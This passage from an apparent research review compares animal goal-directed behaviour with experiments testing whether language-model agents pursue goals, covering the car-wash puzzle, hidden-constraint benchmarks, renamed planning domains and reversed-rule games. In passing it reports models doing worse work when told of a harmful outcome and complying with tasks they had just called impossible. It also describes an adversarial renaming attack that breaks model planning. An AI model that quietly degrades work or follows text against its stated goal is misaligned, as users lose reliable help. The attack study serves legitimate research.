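In the final step, the rats reduced the action that had produced the devalued food significantly more than the other action. Pressing the lever had never given them food they already disliked, so they must have learned separately that the lever produces sugar solution and that sugar solution is now unpleasant, then combined the two.

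Withholding the food is essential. If the lever still delivered sugar solution, a rat might press less simply because each press had become a punishment. For the same reason, an agent's first press on the waterworks panel is more informative than its later ones. The experiment also needs two actions, because a rat that felt ill or had lost its appetite would do less of both.

Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) explain in *Navigation through the complex world* that after extensive training, however, animals often keep working for a reward they no longer want. This is the standard evidence for a habit, an action that the situation triggers whether or not the animal wants the outcome. When researchers disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the animal's actions stay sensitive to devaluation even after this training. A rat may therefore press a lever to get food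 in its first week of training but out of habit months later.

Even before a habit forms, a rat may need direct experience of a food's new value to act on it. Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for foods they had never eaten. He then made some of them hungry and tested them with the lever delivering no food. Hunger should have made the food more valuable, but the hungry rats pressed more than the others only if they had already eaten the food while hungry.

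### Two criteria for a goal-directed action

These experiments suggest that a goal-directed action should change both when its effect changes and when the value of its outcome changes. Mugan and colleagues join these two criteria with "and/or", so meeting either can be enough, but there are good reasons to require both.

Approach triggered by food can pass only the value test. Paul and Mendl report that actions under Pavlovian control respond immediately to changes in motivation. A chick that had just eaten its fill would presumably stop chasing the cup, but when hungry it would still run the wrong way.

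A more sophisticated learner can have the same weakness. Instead of working out the consequences of an action each time, it can store a prediction of which states will follow. This is called a successor representation, and it gives an action *a* the value

V(a) = sum over later states s of M(a, s) × R(s)

where M(a, s) is the stored number of expected visits to state s after the action, usually with distant visits counting for less, and R(s) is the current reward there.

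Suppose a rat can choose between two doors. The left door opens onto a corridor that ends in juice, worth 10, and the right door onto one that ends in pellets, worth 4. The rat has stored predictions that left leads to juice and right to pellets, so it goes left. If the juice becomes worthless, R for juice falls to 0, which lowers the value of going left, and the rat switches to the right door at once.

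Now suppose the juice keeps its value, but the experimenter reconnects the corridors so that the foods swap locations. The rat learns this when the experimenter places it directly in each corridor, past the doors. An animal that plans could work out that the right door now leads to juice. A rat that relies on the successor representation still goes left, because it has not walked through either door since the change and its stored prediction still links the left door to juice. It corrects that prediction only gradually, over further trips. Mugan and colleagues point out that such a learner adapts quickly to new rewards but slowly to new consequences, because the old consequences are built into its stored predictions.

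| What controls the action | When the outcome loses its value | When the action leads somewhere new |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Continues | Continues |
| Approach triggered by food | Stops | Continues |
| Stored predictions of later states | Changes | Continues at first |
| Planning with an up-to-date model | Changes | Changes |

The table lists the behaviour expected before the animal gets new feedback from the action itself. A language-model agent could fail in the same ways. If a ticket asks it to keep a pump running, it may avoid the OFF button because its training text links OFF with stopping. That would be a correct response to a change in what is wanted, but the agent could still press OFF on a crossed panel when asked to stop the pump.

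An agent might also fail in the opposite way, by learning from the log to press whichever button precedes zero flow and still pressing it after receiving a new ticket with instructions to keep the water running. It would adapt to changes in the wiring but not to whether the outcome is still wanted. Applying both changes to the same task would expose either failure.

The thought of an outcome can prompt the action associated with it whether or not the outcome is wanted, so this influence alone does not show that the action is goal-directed. Watson and colleagues describe experiments in which a signal for a food makes an animal work harder for that food, even after the food has lost its value. In a study of smokers, signals for cigarettes increased responding for cigarettes even after the participants had read health warnings.

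### Changing what good work leads to

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman applied something close to the value criterion to seven language models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Earlier research had found that models choose consistently between hypothetical outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman asked whether a model would also work harder for an outcome it tended to choose.

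Each model first chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes were numbers of lives saved, either among people of a given religion or country or among animals of a given species. Others were political policies. These choices were used to estimate a utility for every outcome, separately for each model. The estimates predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting, so the preferences were consistent.

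The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models, which did not see the outcomes, compared the two pieces in both orders and could declare a tie.

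The preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the work. Excluding ties, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The advantage was not reliable in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and allowing the models to reason before writing their essays did not help.

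A null result like this would mean little if the models could not vary their quality or the judges could not detect it. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Share of untied comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Added appeal for maximum effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
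| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, as expected if the models have a text-directed target. An appeal for effort, or a description of the writer as world-class, makes good writing a more likely continuation, while the sponsor's cause is poor evidence of an essay's quality. But a model that aimed to do the assigned task well and didn't care what the sponsor funded would also show no effect of the cause. The study is therefore evidence against models pursuing the outcomes they pick in hypothetical choices, but it leaves open whether they pursue the task itself.

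However, stating a harmful consequence did lower the quality of the models' work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid helping, and they removed outright refusals before the comparison. The models may have been responding to the consequence, or the harmful wording may have triggered a milder form of a trained refusal.

The measurements could also have missed a small effect, because the judges were all language models and separated only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison. Part of the apparent gain in quality may be due to length, since the judges tended to prefer longer texts and appeals for effort made the texts longer, by about 66 words in the failure reports. Automatically tested programming problems avoid this concern, and the results on them agree with the main result. The models solved 57.7% of the problems with a preferred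 outcome at stake, 59.5% with a less preferred one and 57.3% with none. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available because of the cost.

The wording may also have weakened the incentive. In the essay prompt, the instruction to "Focus solely on the essay topic" came after the sponsor's offer, and a model could reasonably take it as a reason to disregard the offer. The appeal for effort came after that instruction, at the end of the prompt, which may have given it an advantage.

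### Stated and experienced consequences

Zhou and Ackerman's study is only loosely comparable to a devaluation experiment. Colwill and Rescorla's rats had two actions with different results and could stop performing one of them, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's models had a single task and could only do it better or worse. The study also left the link between quality and winning unchanged, so it does not address the criterion that an action should change when its effect changes.

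The rats had also tasted the food, whereas no sponsor had ever funded anything for the models. Balleine's hungry rats did not work harder for a food until they had eaten it while hungry, and a model that has only read about a consequence might likewise not work harder to bring it about. The model may also treat the competition as fictional and so expect better work to have no real consequence.

This objection is weaker for a system that works through language. The smokers who read health warnings responded less for cigarettes when no smoking signals were present, so written information can change how much people value an outcome. But they already knew what smoking was like and had reason to believe the warnings. A closer test for a language model would give it several rounds of a task, show it a record of what its work had produced after each one, and then make that result worthless before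 the next round.

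## Written problems whose familiar answer defeats the stated aim

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four leading language models about wanting to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The question is a divergence task because walking is sensible for almost any errand at that distance, but this one has the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash, so driving is the choice that achieves the goal.

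The company Opper then tried the question on 53 models. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 of them chose walking on a single try, and only five chose driving in all ten tries. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 71.5% of 10,000 people who had to pick one of the two options picked driving, a higher rate than 48 of the 53 models achieved.

The text before the question in a prompt makes a large difference to the answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six prompts. With the bare question, the model never chose driving. Adding facts about the car, such as its model and where it was parked, raised the rate to 30%, while instructing the model to write down the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured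 Reasoning* (2026), found that the same instruction worked every time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when used alone, but at most 30% of the time inside a long prompt of the kind companies use in products. The gain from stating the task fits either explanation of the model's behaviour, because once the model has written that the car needs to get to the car wash, driving is the plausible continuation of its own text.

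For many models, the plausible answer to the original question is probably now the correct one. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the research scientist Marina Danilevsky says that the question no longer fools models because they have learned it from discussions on Reddit. Her colleague Chris Hay adds that the failures came mostly from smaller models and from models with extended reasoning switched off. Neither gives measurements, but a correct answer to a famous puzzle is weak evidence of reasoning anyway, so later studies used newly written problems.

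### Varying the distance and the goal separately

Li and colleagues measured how strongly each part of the question pulls on the answer. They ran open-weight models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read, and calculated a score for each prompt:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. The first version of the study, from March 2026, covered six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All six favoured walking under each of six phrasings.

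The researchers then replaced either the phrase about the goal or the phrase about the distance and recorded how much the score changed. If a model understood the problem, the distance would not matter as long as the goal was a clean car, and changing the goal to buying a coffee would reverse the answer. But the March version reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal.

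A revised version of the study shows that this range depends on how the phrases are replaced. It holds when each phrase is replaced by one with the opposite implication ("buy a coffee" for the goal, 100 km for the distance). For the same six models, the ratios run from 1.3 to 37 when a blank replaces the phrase and from 1.2 to 19 when a vaguer phrase does. The coffee and 100 km replacements also differ in strength, since 100 km is an extreme distance and buying a coffee is an ordinary errand. Li and colleagues now treat the ratio only as a rough ranking, in which distance usually outweighs the goal.

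A second experiment, with clearer results, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 km, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is better if the shop is close. The coffee shop trip is a matched control, and it also confirms that walking is each model's usual answer at short range.

| Model | Shortest distance at which it favours driving to the car wash | Shortest distance at which it favours driving to the coffee shop |
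|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | Never, up to 100 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

The goal clearly matters, because every model switches to driving at shorter distances when the errand is a car wash. But distance still affects their choice, when it should have no effect and a goal pursuer's curve for the car wash would be flat. The two curves for each model have similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car-wash curve is lower. This resembles the predictors whose log-odds add evidence of success to typicality without cancelling it, although a correlation can't show that typicality keeps its full weight.

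GPT-OSS-120B, which Li and colleagues added in the revision, chose driving under all six phrasings. Its preference for driving still weakened as the distance shrank, so the same bias towards walking is present even though its answers are correct. These scores are taken before a model writes anything, and reasoning at length might remove the effect.

### A benchmark of hidden constraints

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts, to test whether the problem goes beyond car washes. Each of the main prompts sets a tempting cue, such as nearness, speed or low cost, against an unstated requirement. In one, the model must choose the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs, either carrying it alone or hiring movers. Others involve a shop that doesn't offer the needed service or a step that has to come first.

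Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and under the strict criterion a prompt counted as solved only if all ten answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 74.6%, and Qwen3-32B lowest, at 49.6%. These totals include prompts with no hidden constraint, so they don't measure how well a model resists the cue. On the 142 main problems alone, strict scores ranged from 44.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 84% of individual answers were right. The models did worst on problems like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, with 62% of answers right, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of constraint.

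### When the constraint is gone

If the less obvious option is always correct on such problems, a model can score well by always choosing it, without identifying the constraint. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the problems to remove the constraint, which made the obvious option correct. In the rewritten car-wash problem, the user only wants to pick up a gift card at the counter, so walking is fine.

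Twelve of the fourteen models did worse on the rewritten problems. The average strict score fell from 69% to 51%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 82% to 47%. Some correct answers to the original problems must therefore have come from a general leaning towards the more demanding option. A model with that leaning answers that it would drive to a nearby car wash out of habit, because the question looks like a trap, rather than because of what driving there achieves.

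The two exceptions were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the March version cited their improvement as a sign of genuine reasoning. But both had scored below 50% on the original problems, among the lowest of all the models. A tendency to choose the easy option would produce the same pattern.

The rewritten problems were also poor controls. They differed in length from the originals by ten words on average, and when Li and colleagues later audited 100 pairs, only four met their standard for a minimal change. They built a replacement called CORE-100, in which the two prompts in each pair differ in a single fact and by at most two words in length. Human raters had to agree on the better action for each prompt, and that action had to differ between the two. In July 2026, ten models answered each prompt seven times. The table shows results for six of these models, based on each model's most common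 answer.

| Model | Changes its answer correctly | Always takes the demanding option | Always takes the easy option |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88 pairs | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 23 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 | 39 | 19 |

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show why the control is necessary. The model answered correctly every time the constraint was present, so it would have scored perfectly on a test without the control. But in 19 of the 100 pairs, it still recommended the demanding option when the constraint was absent. All ten models made this error more often than the opposite one. The human raters chose the demanding option in 96.5% of their ratings when the constraint was present and in 9.8% when it was absent. These figures include scenarios that the researchers later dropped.

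The conclusion from March therefore holds only in a weaker form. Nine of the ten models changed their answer correctly in most pairs, so they were not following a fixed reflex, but all of them still show some bias towards the demanding option. Exposure to trick questions could have caused this bias, but training on human approval could also encourage it, because people seldom complain about cautious advice.

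### Hints, lists and traps that models notice

If a model has the relevant fact but fails to use it, a reminder should help. In the March results, a slight hint, such as emphasis on the words "my car", raised strict accuracy from 59% to 75%. CORE-100 tested this more carefully by adding a clause that states the requirement, for example that a couch is too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%, while models already near 100% had no room to improve. A control clause of similar length and form, meant only to draw attention to the scene, changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points, so the improvement evidently came from stating the fact.

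Asking models to produce the reminder themselves has worked less well. The March version reported that an instruction to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.4 by six to nine points and left Gemini 3.1 Pro unchanged. Li and colleagues later separated the two kinds of problem and found that Llama's strict score had fallen by ten points where a constraint was present and risen by thirty where there was none, because the list made it choose the easy option more often. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds. On CORE-100, the same instruction did not reliably improve how well four models told the two versions apart.

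Models sometimes fail even when they have noticed the problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 requests that are physically impossible but full of numbers that invite a calculation, such as a plan for lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. A correct response points out the impossibility and does not supply the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, while eight of the twelve models stayed below 30%. Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed on them, so these rates don't indicate how often models fail in ordinary use.

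GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, pointed out the impossibility but carried out the task anyway in 44% of cases, more often than it avoided the trap. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 13.5%. Models that had complied in this way could often state the relevant fact when Wu and colleagues asked about it outside the task, so inability is a poor explanation for these answers. An adviser that cared only about the result would have no reason to write a plan it had just called impossible. A text-directed system might still write one because a calculation usually follows a request for one, and an approval-directed system might do so because users tend to like getting what they asked for. A model could also have taken the request as a hypothetical exercise, in which case the plan would be harmless.

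### Planning problems with random or misleading names

In everyday questions, it is not always clear which answer is usual or how strongly a model favors it. Formal planning problems offer more control because an experimenter can rename everything in them without changing the solution. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The problem defines what each action requires and what it changes. A conventional planning program uses only those definitions, so it performs the same whatever the actions are called.

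Researchers have used two kinds of renaming, which test different things. The first uses random names, which remove the usual action. If random strings replaced the labels ON and OFF at the waterworks, the agent would have only the log to go by. Neither label would point to the wrong button, so an agent that pressed it would have misread the log. The second uses misleading names, and only this kind creates a divergence task. For example, crossing the wires while keeping the labels sets their familiar meaning against the goal.

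*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty sets of names for the four Blocksworld actions. One set consists of random strings such as "tltezi". Another uses the unrelated words "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". A third uses "release", "grasp", "separate" and "combine". If these are assigned in the usual order, "release" means picking up a block and "grasp" means putting it down, so each word suggests the opposite of its action.

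Most of the evidence on current models comes from tests that use random names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, some with plans of more than a thousand steps. They checked every plan with a validation program.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
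|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 solved some problems with ordinary names and none with random ones. Earlier results like this led many researchers to conclude that language models match familiar patterns and do not plan. The strongest models no longer produce such results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems when the names were random, though it wrote much longer reasoning. It also recognised some of the disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld, and may have drawn on solutions it had seen in training. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems in total, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

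Uninformative names still make models plan worse in some settings. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the words that describe the state of the blocks with uninformative ones. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no words replaced to 40% with all of them replaced. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed and impossible actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps action names meaningful, on the grounds that obscure names would test symbol handling rather than the natural-language planning that developers claim for their agents. That objection is fair if the question is how well a model plans in practice, but if the question is what the model is aiming at, a drop under random names mainly shows that it had been relying on the meanings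 of the words.

Misleading names are the more relevant test, but the evidence on them is harder to interpret. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) distinguish "non-specific" from "deceptive" names and report results for the deceptive kind. They tested models from October 2024 and aimed to show that checking its own plans helps a model, not to compare the two kinds of name.

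Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to generate replacement names that make other models fail at planning. They first trained it on sets of random words that had caused many failures, then rewarded it whenever the target model's plan did not reach the goal, with a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. A second model read the target's reasoning and suggested where it was vulnerable. The resulting names cut planning performance by over 70%, even for reasoning models that handle randomised names fairly well, and also worked against models with other architectures. The models often seemed to understand the renamed domain but still planned badly in it.

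This shows that names alone can make a strong planner fail, but not that the models followed a word's familiar meaning over its definition. The training rewarded any name that caused failure. A name can be far from the original meaning without suggesting the opposite action, and some strings may disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

A cleaner experiment would use the same problems in three versions: with accurate names, with random strings, and with the accurate names swapped between opposite actions. Suppose a model solved 90% of the problems in the first version, 80% in the second and 50% in the third. Removing the familiar cue would have lowered its score by 10 points, and making the cue misleading would have lowered it by another 30. If the model misreads "release", its plans should fail specifically where it uses the word to mean letting go of a block, and a validation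 program could count those failures.

### What an answer shows when nobody carries it out

A long valid plan is good evidence that a model can keep track of what each action changes, since writing one generally requires this. A world-directed system needs that ability, but so does a text-directed system that accurately continues the work of a competent planner. The car wash problem doesn't distinguish between targets either. Once a model has recognised that the car has to be there, "drive" is what a competent adviser would write, what the user would accept, and what would get the car clean. Even a model that changed its answer correctly in all 100 pairs of CORE-100 could have any of the three targets.

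Wrong answers are also ambiguous. More than a quarter of the people in Opper's comparison chose walking, though they presumably want a clean car when they set out to wash one. They were answering a short question with nothing at stake. Someone who actually walked to the car wash would notice the mistake on arrival, but a written question ends before the mistake has any effect. A model that recommends walking may also have answered hastily, and its answer alone doesn't show what it would do if it reached the car wash without a car.

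Written problems are most informative when an experimenter varies them systematically. The distance experiment showed that the usual answer influenced even a model that always answered correctly, and removing the constraint showed that some correct answers had not depended on it. Neither experiment can show that a model chooses an action for its result, because the model's part ends when it finishes writing. Showing that requires a task in which the model's actions have effects and it has to discover the rules by acting.

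## Interactive environments whose rules contradict expectation

In an interactive environment, an agent can learn from the result of an action that its assumption was wrong. If it tries the wrong tool on a locked chest, the chest stays shut and the agent sees the failure in the next line of its prompt. Researchers have built environments that use this feedback, in which the usual action fails and the agent has to work out what succeeds.

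### Unfamiliar rules and reversed rules

Unfamiliar rules, like the random names in Blocksworld, leave an agent without a usual action, while reversed rules, like the misleading names, make the usual action fail.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so an agent has to discover from its own moves what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day when it was connected to the games by a different program, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's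 context.

These games contain no familiar action to resist, so a high score is evidence that a model can learn rules, not evidence of what it is aiming for. The scores still help in judging the experiments below, because a model that cannot learn new rules will fail a reversed task whatever it is aiming for. Several of those experiments used models from before the spring of 2026, when even the best model learned almost nothing in such games.

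### Worlds the agent has to work out

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, altered the rules of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Mining stone might yield diamonds, cows might attack, and lava might be harmless. The changes affected the terrain, the means of survival or the steps needed to make things. The study used seven altered worlds, one for each combination of these three kinds of change, with ordinary Crafter as the control. A search program confirmed that every achievement was still possible in the altered worlds.

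Agents running on GPT-4 received a text description of the screen and had to infer the new rules by playing. They did worse in the altered worlds than in ordinary Crafter, and how much worse depended on the kind and number of changes. Agents trained from scratch in each world for a million steps also did worse, although they had no expectations from text. The altered worlds were therefore probably harder in themselves, which may explain part of GPT-4's decline. GPT-4 did better when Tang and colleagues made it write down its inferred rules after each subgoal, which suggests that it had been learning the rules poorly.

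Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOENV*, had coding agents write 36 small environments, eight of which reversed ordinary meanings, for example by making poison restore health. Seven models averaged 40.7% in the reversed environments and 34.9% in the others, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that the reversed environments were easier. They therefore took environments with ordinary meanings and inverted only what the agent saw, keeping the underlying rules the same, and found that scores fell by 68.8% compared with the original display.

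They describe three of these inverted environments, all played by Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Change to the display | Information in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the critical point in a field | Strengths from 0 to 3 appear in reverse order | A legend calling 0 critical and 3 stable, and a warning that meanings may be inverted | 26.7% |
| Reach a treasure in 40 steps | Walls and open floor swap symbols | A legend with the old meanings | 0% |
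| Fill in missing pixels | Colour 0 appears as 15, colour 1 as 14, and so on | A hint that higher numbers usually mean stronger features | 8.6% |

In the first two tasks, the agent stated that the display might be reversed and still scored badly. Neither case is a clear example of the knowing-doing gap from the bandit task, though both resemble it. In the treasure task, the agent moved through a supposed wall and correctly concluded that the symbols had been swapped. It then searched inefficiently and ran out of steps, which could happen even to an agent that had fully accepted the new meanings. In the field task, the agent often suspected an inversion, but in the example Zhang and colleagues give, it went towards the points marked 0. If the display worked as they describe, the target appeared as 3, so the agent had noticed a reversal without working out what was reversed.

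The agent's behaviour in the pixel task is closer to that of a text-directed agent. It saw neighbours marked 15, 15 and 11, wrote the majority value, 15, and received an error and no reward. It kept reasoning the same way for many steps. The chicks in the looking-glass runway also repeated a failing approach, but they could see their food cup retreat each time, whereas the agent learned only that its colour was wrong. An agent trying to finish the picture might have made the same repeated error if it never considered that the scale could be reversed.

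### Altered laws of nature

In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to discover a scientific law from simulated experiments. Each law had an original and an altered version, with the same controls and measurements. In one altered world, the period of a pendulum depends on the mass of the bob. In another, the electric force between two charges is inversely proportional to the distance between them instead of to its square. The prompt included the statement that the world "may differ from familiar laws", but did not specify whether it did in a given case.

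The agents submitted a formula, which Zhao and colleagues tested on new inputs. A formula counted as accurate if all its predictions were within a set tolerance, and as exact only if it also matched the true expression. Some laws were famous ones, such as Ohm's law and Kepler's third law. Others came from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. For GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models, the results were:

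| Laws | Evidence | Accurate: original | Accurate: altered | Exact: original | Exact: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | None | 57% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| Famous | Four given measurements | 100% | 20% | 67% | 0% |
| Famous | Experiments of its choice | 100% | 95% | 63% | 2% |
| Recent | Four given measurements | 90% | 42% | 21% | 10% |
| Recent | Experiments of its choice | 100% | 99% | 19% | 17% |

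Zhao and colleagues emphasise how often Astra found the exact formula. Altering a famous law cut its success from 63% to 2%, even when it chose its own experiments. They suggest that familiarity with a law keeps models from accepting an altered version, but the rest of the table supports a weaker conclusion. Astra wrote down more than a third of the famous laws exactly without taking measurements, so much of its success on the originals was recall. For recent laws, which it presumably could not recall, altering the law made little difference when Astra could experiment. It also made accurate predictions for 95% of the altered famous laws, so it had not held on to the familiar formula when its measurements contradicted it.

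The comparison between famous and recent laws is imperfect because the two sets were altered in different ways. Some famous laws gained a new term, which makes the exact expression harder to find whether or not the original is familiar. The simulator also has no measurement noise, so a flexible formula can fit the data closely without having the right form.

Weaker models lost much more accuracy. When models chose their own experiments on famous laws, altering the laws reduced the share of accurate formulas from 75% to 35% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 48% to 7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But Terra's share also fell from 26% to 6% on recent laws, where it had no familiar law to rely on, so a general difficulty with the altered formulas could explain much of its loss. Astra, the judge, gave Terra's explanations of the altered recent laws 0.82 out of 1. Terra could often describe how the inputs affected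 the result without producing a formula that worked.

In another version of the task, the prompt gave agents both formulas, and they had to determine which applied. Without measurements, Astra's submissions were accurate in 98% of the worlds with an original famous law and in none of those with an altered one, which is direct evidence that the familiar law is its usual answer. With measurements, its submissions were accurate in all worlds of both kinds. A world-directed agent would show this change, but the prompt also said that laws might differ, which makes testing both formulas carefully a plausible continuation.

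### When the prompt contains the true rules

Stating the rules is the clearest way to rule out poor rule learning as an explanation for failure. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this with the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, whose rules are sentences made of movable word blocks on the board. While the blocks spell WALL IS STOP, walls block the player. If the player pushes one of those words away, walls become passable, and if the blocks spell WALL IS YOU, the player controls the walls.

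In the familiar levels, rules such as WALL IS STOP match what a reader would expect. In the reversed levels, rules such as LAVA IS SAFE contradict it. Each prompt contained the map and a list of the active rules. Xu and colleagues compared models that wrote out a sequence of moves with models that wrote a program to solve the level:

| Player | Familiar rules | Reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing moves | 62% | 13% |
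| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program | 71% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing moves | 58% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program | 69% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, writing moves | 18% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, writing a program | 40% | 31% |
| People, after a tutorial video | 96% | 82% |

Gemini lost 49 points when it wrote moves, although the prompt contained the rules and it wrote longer reasoning for the reversed levels. Xu and colleagues call this "semantic inertia", the tendency of learned associations to override rules in the prompt. They report that models fell back on familiar physics even after acknowledging a rule that contradicted it. These results are better evidence of a gap between knowing and acting than the AutoEnv cases, because the agent did not have to discover the rules.

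Human scores also fell, by 13 points. People may have the same inertia, or the reversed levels may require harder plans. The models were at a further disadvantage because they wrote all their moves in advance and couldn't correct a mistake when a move failed. In that respect, the task was more like a written problem than an interactive one.

Xu and colleagues used a simpler test that doesn't require long plans. They gave smaller open models a position with a counterintuitive rule and measured the probability of the next move that the rule required, minus the probability of the move that ordinary associations suggested. A negative difference means that the model favored the move suggested by association. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the difference was −0.18 when the prompt stated the rule in a sentence and +0.29 when it used code. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in all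 three families tested when the rule was in a sentence, but did better when it was in code.

A model that pursued the goal and understood both notations equally well would choose the same move in each. The reversal between sentences and code therefore fits a model that chooses based on what usually follows the words. Text about lava usually goes on to describe danger, but a variable named "lava" can take any value. Alternatively, code may have made the rule easier to understand. These models answered without reasoning, so the result may not hold for current agents that reason before acting.

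Training can reduce the effect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with only 7 billion parameters to turn the rules into a small simulator, which a conventional search program then used to choose moves. With ordinary training, the system solved 60% of the reversed levels. With training data that paired each map with two contradictory sets of rules, so that the model could not predict the right simulator from the map alone, it solved 76%. The search program did the same job in both cases, so the gain came from representing the rules more accurately. Much of the original failure may therefore have occurred when the model worked out what the rules implied, before it chose between actions.

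### How far poor rule learning explains the failures

Poor rule learning is a strong explanation for the results from Mars and AutoEnv, where agents received no correct statement of the rules. It is a weaker explanation for SciGame, where the strongest model succeeded almost as often with altered laws as with the original ones. Only the *Baba Is You* prompts listed all the true rules. Performance still collapsed there, although the models also had to combine the rules into a plan.

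Even an agent that learned perfectly would not switch actions at once. If it has read thousands of stories in which keys open chests, it should not give up on keys because one jams. The stronger its earlier evidence, the more reason it has to try again. An agent may therefore persist with the usual action even when it is trying to achieve the goal. To judge whether it persists too long, an experimenter has to know what it should believe after each failure. Nobody knows this for a commercial model, because nobody knows exactly what its training data implied.

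### A game with a known author

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, solved this problem by writing the training data themselves. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games, so they knew everything the models had been trained on.

In each game, obstacles block the exit from a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. A locked chest might come with a key (the default tool) and a hammer. In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces the word "nothing" in both worlds, so the player can't tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or because the rules changed.

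The rational belief follows from Bayes' rule. If locks change with probability *c*, the belief that this one has changed, after *k* failures of the key, should be

b(k) = c ÷ [c + (1 − c) × 0.2^k]

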